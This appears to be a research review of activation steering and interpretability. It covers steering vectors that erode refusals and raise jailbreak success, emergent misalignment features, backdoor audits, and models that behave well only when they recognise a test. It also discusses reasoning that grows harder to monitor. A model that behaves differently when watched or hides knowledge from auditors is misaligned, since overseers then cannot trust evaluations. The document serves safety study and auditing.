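These two findings are compatible if refusal depends on several directions. Suppose there are five, equally important and at right angles to one another, and each steering vector pushes against all five equally. A vector's overlap with any one direction would then predict the side effect perfectly, but removing that overlap would remove only a fifth of the side effect. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and add that later layers may recreate the removed part.

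Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had more success by learning which part to remove. They searched for a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the steering effect and adding no refusals of harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 1.5% without steering and 12.5% with the original steering vectors. Removing the known refusal direction lowered the rate only to 10.8%, but removing the learned direction lowered it to 2.3%. The method also worked on kinds of attack not used in the search.

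So a better vector can avoid some side effects, which would be impossible if any push of that size caused them. In two Qwen models, the repaired vectors even lowered attack success below the unsteered rate, so the original vectors seem to have contained parts that strengthened refusal as well as parts that weakened it.

This is limited evidence about single-feature steering. Li and Kasneci tested only three traits, chosen because they were easy to steer, and their vectors didn't come from an SAE. They also searched at low steering strengths, where the model's response is close to linear and a harmful part of the vector is easier to isolate. At higher strengths, such as when the steering vector is half as long as the residual stream vector, the damage may not come from any single part of the steering vector.

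### The cost of successful steering

Steering can do what researchers want and still make the model worse in other ways. In an early example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They found features that were active when it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose one that reliably increased refusals when they clamped it to a high value.

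| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a set of test prompts that includes many disguised requests. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores on knowledge and mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general ability than people had thought.

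The size of the push is at least as plausible a cause of the lower scores as entanglement with refusal. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 roughly tripled Phi-3 Mini's drop in MMLU accuracy, from about 10 percentage points to 33. Strongly pushing features unrelated to refusal also lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy. If clamping random features to 12 lowered Phi-3 Mini's scores just as much, entanglement with refusal would not be the explanation.

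Some side effects of steering don't appear in the usual tests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering to reduce over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods of making a steering vector, none based on SAE features. They designed every method to preserve legitimate refusals, for example by including harmful requests with refusals among the examples that the vector should preserve.

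They then ran three kinds of check. They tested general ability, refusal of plain harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests with a jailbreak in front. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a difference of averages:

| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, answered | 84% | 92% |
| The same on a harder set | 43% | 58% |
| MMLU | 55% | 48% |
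| GSM8K | 45% | 50% |
| Plain harmful requests, handled safely | 97% | 93% |
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak, handled safely | 55% | 27% |

The changes on the two benchmarks were not statistically significant. The steered model became more helpful and still refused almost all plain harmful requests, but the share of requests it handled safely under jailbreaks fell by half, which only the last row shows. That share fell by 5 to 30 percentage points for every combination of the four models and five methods.

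To explain the side effect, Goyal and Daumé examined activations in Qwen2.5-7B. Activations for jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, lay close to those for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests may therefore also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones, in which case the side effect comes from the vector's direction. The study did not include a random-direction control, however, so part of the drop may be damage that random vectors also do.

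The problem also occurs outside refusal. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text instead of their own memory, the steering worked but also made them more prone to errors when the text was irrelevant or misleading.

### Models that recover in the middle of an answer

A test can also understate the effect of a push if the model recovers partway through its answer, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes does. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measured how often this happens in two Llama and three Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and amplified an unrelated SAE feature at every token of the answer. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model then split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started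 again, and scored each attempt.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was amplified. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, though with a stray reference to a law of optics.

When steered with SAE features, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its answers. In about half of those, the last attempt was better than the first, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Steering vectors made without an SAE, from the model's activations on random Wikipedia articles, gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so recovery doesn't seem to depend on steering with an SAE feature.

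Off-topic text alone can explain most of the restarts, without assuming that the model detects the interference with its activations. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginnings of off-topic answers as the start of its own answer, it started again 7% to 13.5% of the time. The push makes restarts rarer and less successful. The steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time on the same questions, and about 50% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 95% for the unsteered model.

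It is less clear how the model then stays on topic while the push is still on. Recent on-topic text may encourage more of the same. To test this, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text by how relevant they were to the question. Answers with no help scored 8.7, continuations of an on-topic passage supplied by the researchers scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore seems to explain about half of the improvement. But the researchers took the third group from episodes in which the model recovered, so its high score may partly reflect that selection.

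They also looked for features involved in recovery by comparing answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong ones, and found 26. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features of similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, not significantly different from the original 3.8%. The chosen features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it happens without them. On 20 new questions, zeroing the chosen features also lowered the recovery rate, from 5.0% to 3.8%, but the difference was only about three answers.

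The labels of these features are again a poor guide. "Hesitation and uncertainty markers" sounds like part of a restart, but another of the 26 has a label about acknowledgments sections of academic texts. About half the features were no more active on off-topic answers than on relevant ones.

A recovery rate of 3.8% is too low to explain why steering so often fails, but the rate rose to 14.8% when the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. A model could also recover from steering meant to make it safer if its prompt tells it to check its work. The researchers didn't test safety steering, but they point out that a model can't distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering.

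### Controls for a steering claim

The following controls would reveal most of these problems. Researchers should count broken answers separately in all of them, because a broken answer can be mistaken for either a safe response or a lost refusal.

- Random directions: steer with many random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. Random features from the same SAE are a stricter control, because they may disrupt the model more than random vectors do. If a feature chosen in advance has a larger effect than all of 99 random ones, the odds of this happening by luck are 1 in 100. A single random feature can't show how much such effects vary.
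- Several strengths: test the feature at several strengths, because its effect can reverse as the push grows, and run the random controls at the same strengths.
- Both signs: amplify and suppress the feature, and compare each result with the unsteered model, not just with the other.
- Untargeted behaviours: test general ability, but also behaviours close to the target. Random vectors barely changed Llama's MMLU score while breaking refusals that had been completely reliable. Someone who steers a model to answer more harmless requests should check that it still refuses harmful ones, and someone who steers it to refuse more should check that it still answers harmless ones.
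- Hostile prompts: repeat the safety tests with jailbreaks, including kinds that played no part in making or choosing the vector. Goyal and Daumé's steered models passed with plain harmful requests and failed only when someone tried to get around their refusals.

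## How one feature compares with prompting and training, and what it is still used for

A feature can pass all these controls and still be a poor way to change a model's behaviour. A developer can also write an instruction or train the model further, so steering is only worth using if it has some advantage over those methods. The standard is lower in an experiment, where steering only needs to change the behaviour more than steering in a random direction does. Some damage to the output is also acceptable, because no user depends on it.

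### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. It tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from the labels of features in public SAEs for those models. For methods that need training data, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers containing the concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers put it before each instruction.

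A judge model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero, while an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5.

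The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection column gives the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
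| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

If every nonzero score were 1.2 (the score for ratings of 1, 1 and 2), these averages would mean that prompting scored above zero about three times in four and an SAE feature about one time in seven. In concept-by-concept comparisons, prompting beat the SAE feature 94.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

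The researchers tried 14 steering strengths and chose the best one separately for each concept, using five of its ten test instructions to choose and the other five to score. Jørgensen and Hansen's complaint that AxBench used one strength for all features therefore doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Choosing a strength from five instructions is noisy, but this affected the other steering vectors too.

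Bad automatic labels explain part of the gap, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature's label was wrong, the researchers tested the feature on a concept it didn't represent, while the other methods learned the concept from examples. But when they used the training data to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly while steering didn't improve. The linear probe showed an even clearer difference between the two, with excellent detection but worse steering than the SAE features.

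Choosing features by their effects, the third view's remedy, seems to close less than half of the gap with prompting. Arad and colleagues' filter raised the average score to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.075 in AxBench, though the two studies' scores are only roughly comparable.

ReFT-r1 also adds a single vector, and at layer 10 of the smaller model it scored 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting, so the low scores don't show that one direction is too little to steer with. It fell well behind prompting on the larger model, mostly because prompting improved. Training a vector doesn't always work, since another trained vector in the same comparison scored 0.026, the lowest of all.

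AxBench tests whether a method can get a model to work a topic into an answer, the kind of request prompts handle best. It doesn't test whether a method can stop a model from doing something harmful when a user pushes for it. Wu and colleagues mention that jailbreaks can get around prompting and fine-tuning, which is one reason to want an alternative. They also cite a narrow task on which SAEs did very well: preventing a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code.

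### An Eiffel Tower version of the demonstration

AxBench's results are hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude, which seemed to work well. An attempt to repeat that demonstration on the open model Llama 3.1 8B with the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge helps explain the difference.

The experimenters found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of Llama. Steering worked best at a strength of about half the typical length of the residual stream vector, or roughly twice the feature's highest recorded activation. Anthropic had steered Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the maximum, but in Llama anything above about four times almost always produced gibberish. Nobody knows why Claude stayed coherent at a so much higher multiple.

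The best strength also depended on the prompt, and no single coefficient worked for both "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and broke down at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

The steered model averaged 0.44 on 400 instructions scored using the AxBench method. The unsteered model averaged 1.67 with a system prompt to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every answer.

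Clamping the feature to a fixed value made the tower appear more often than adding a fixed vector did, without hurting fluency. In AxBench, however, clamping had done worse than adding. Less random sampling and a penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent.

The experimenters searched for the best combination of strengths for eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers, but the overall score was only marginally higher than with one feature, and the model mentioned the tower slightly less often. The features may be redundant, so that one already has the effect that the others would add. The search may also have missed the best combination, because the scores were very noisy. The result doesn't contradict the finding that refusal depends on hundreds of features, because mentioning a landmark is a much simpler behaviour.

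Even after this tuning, a plain instruction still worked better than steering. The Golden Gate demonstration was impressive partly because people judged it by how thoroughly the bridge dominated the model's answers, while AxBench gives no credit for an answer that doesn't address the question.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

Writing an instruction takes almost no effort, but steering with SAE features requires training an SAE first. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could be used for steering instead, which would avoid that training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, their automatically generated descriptions and an estimate of what each one adds to the output.

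These neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but that could be a strong or a weak result, because AxBench's trained vectors scored anywhere from 0.026 to 0.543. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage is that a researcher can use them immediately for a new concept, without labelled data.

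Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study what training had done to a model. They took fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given flaws, such as backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find the planted behaviour. In models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, they found that most of the training methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

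### Steering written into the weights

The Golden Gate demonstration was brief, but a developer can also build steering's effect into the model's weights, so lasting use may not look like steering.

Suppose a layer multiplies its internal activations x by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. If the developer replaces W with W + dsᵀ, the layer adds

Wx + (s · x)d

The result is the original output plus a shift along d. The vector s determines how large the shift is in each context. The model then runs at its usual speed with no extra code.

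GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made an edit of this kind when researchers prompted it to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, used them to build a direction for looping, and changed the weights along that direction. A widely read blog post presented this as a new way of programming networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026) that the edit is equivalent to activation steering with a strength that depends on the context. They improved the result by training the sensor.

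The edit is good evidence that steering can fix a real fault, in this case a model repeating itself. But the direction came from examples made for that fault rather than from a named SAE feature, and the steering varied with the context. Ordinary single-feature steering lacks both advantages. Repetition is also easy to recognise, while clean examples of hidden dishonesty are much harder to write.

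### Finding the cause of a bad fine-tune

The case for using steering in experiments is stronger. The best example comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, misbehaves in many others. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests that models learn different personas from their training text, some helpful and honest and others careless or misleading.

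To find out what the bad fine-tuning had changed, the researchers ran the model before and after it and listed the SAE features whose activation had changed most. They then steered with each listed feature, sampled many answers and had a judge model grade them. Steering is the real test of whether a feature causes the behavior, but testing all two million features in the SAE would take too much compute, so the researchers used the change in activation to choose which ones to test.

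*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports several "misaligned persona" features. The toxic persona feature controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly, and its activity could predict whether a model would become misaligned. A partial replication, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found similar features for villains and gaslighting in small Llama and Qwen models.

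OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also uses steering to link aligned behaviour to several features that became less active after fine-tuning. The bad training had therefore strengthened some personas and weakened others. A researcher who looked only for a "bad" feature to turn down would have missed the weakened ones.

Steering identified the features, but fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's alignment. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) combines the two tools more closely in work on sycophancy, using SAEs and linear probes to choose a small set of neurons and then training only those. In both cases, features help researchers understand or locate the problem, and the model doesn't need continued steering afterwards.

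### Replacing the first step with attribution

The two-step method can miss the most important features, because the ones that change most during fine-tuning don't necessarily cause the misbehaviour. It also requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced the first step with one that works on a single model.

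Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular answer. The exact way to measure this would be to set the feature's reading back to its average and see how much less likely the answer becomes. That would take a separate run for each of two million features, so the researchers use an approximation:

attribution = −(g · d)((h − h̄) · d)

Here h is the residual stream vector, h̄ is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's decoder direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as h changes, where a lower loss means a more likely answer. One calculation of g is enough for all features.

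Suppose feature A has a reading of 6, compared with an average of 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Its attribution is 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1. Feature B lowers the loss by more, 0.5 per unit, but its reading is at its average, so its attribution is zero. Steering with B might well produce the behaviour, but B had no part in this answer. An auditor who wants to know why a model misbehaved should look at A first.

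The researchers then sample a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt and subtract one attribution from the other. A feature that only helps the model write fluent English supports both answers, so its attributions largely cancel out.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this on two models. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation, and steered with each one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They also show the typical range of effects from random features.

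Of all the features tested, the same one had the largest effect on both measures. Amplifying it in well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as long political argument and emotionally charged public commentary, and the steered answers as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature after examining the texts, the answers and the words it promotes, such as "outrage" and "unleash".

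Someone searching feature labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would have missed a feature about political commentary. The feature may have both effects because it makes the model more extreme in whatever it is doing, which produces aggression in one setting and excessive agreement in the other.

Attribution may not predict reversals, because it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's average and current values, and so describes small changes near the model's ordinary state. It might correctly identify a feature like Anthropic's unsafe-code feature as a cause of a bad action, even though strongly amplifying that feature would produce refusals. To confirm the cause, a researcher should turn the feature down from its ordinary level, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did in the misaligned models.

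### Suppressing a model's suspicion of a test

Auditors also use steering to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will pass the test and may misbehave later. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but such a result is weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognized that it was being tested.

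If a model can tell it is being tested, evaluators can make the tests more realistic. They can also use steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then run the same tests again. Anthropic used steering this way with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses that work as the motivating example for the Google DeepMind interpretability team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving immediate safety problems.

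For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also measured the model's unspoken awareness and searched training transcripts for unspoken awareness of being graded. Reading the model's written reasoning can't reveal this awareness.

In the suppression experiment, the neutral-sentence controls help to separate the effect of lower awareness from the effect of steering in any direction, but they don't rule out every other explanation. Suspecting a test is a kind of wariness, so the vector may also carry some general caution. Since amplifying paranoia made Mythos Preview more careful, suppressing wariness might make it reckless even if being watched had never affected its behaviour. Worse behaviour under suppression therefore wouldn't by itself show that the model had been behaving well for the testers. A useful extra control would be to suppress a vector for caution unrelated to tests. If that raised misbehaviour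 just as much, the original result would be weak evidence about the role of evaluation awareness.

### When suppression changes nothing, or helps

If an auditor suppresses a feature labelled "deception" and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may be honest. The feature may also have been inactive already, other features may have the same effect, or the feature may respond to stories about lying rather than to the model's own deception, as seems to have happened in the failed attempts to stop Llama from lying in a game.

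How reassuring the result should be depends on how often the method catches a model that really is deceptive. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is an even chance that a model is hiding something. Suppose also that suppression exposes 30% of the models that are, and wrongly makes 2% of honest models look bad. If nothing changes, the chance that the model is hiding something is

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.42

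The auditor has learned very little. If the method exposed 90% of deceptive models, the same result would lower the chance that the model is deceptive to about 9%. Auditors have to measure this detection rate on models with planted flaws, and the rate may be different for flaws that arise on their own.

If suppressing a feature makes the model more honest, and suppressing random features doesn't, the feature is probably one cause of the dishonesty. Amplifying it wouldn't necessarily make the model less honest, since steering in either direction reduced Mythos Preview's search for credentials. The model may also have changed only how it talks, so an auditor should check what it did as well as whether its reasoning still mentions deceiving anyone.

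A reversed effect can also make an honest model look dishonest. If a "deception" feature also helps a model recognise dishonesty and avoid it, suppressing the feature could make an honest model lie. An auditor who trusted the label would then blame the model for lies that the steering caused. Bad behaviour under steering is therefore better treated as a lead to follow up with prompts and realistic tests that don't change the model's activations.

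### From pushing to reading

Newer auditing tools often read activations without changing them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

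Reading avoids the problems of pushing too hard or causing side effects, and a description can express more than a short label. But the training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require them to be faithful. A description also can't show that the belief caused the behaviour. The researchers therefore checked their findings in other ways, including changing the prompt and using other interpretability techniques. Steering can be one of these checks, as it was in OpenAI's second step.

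*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change of emphasis at Anthropic. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning reveals less, auditors will depend more on internal evidence and will need experiments such as steering to test whether what they find affects the model's behaviour.
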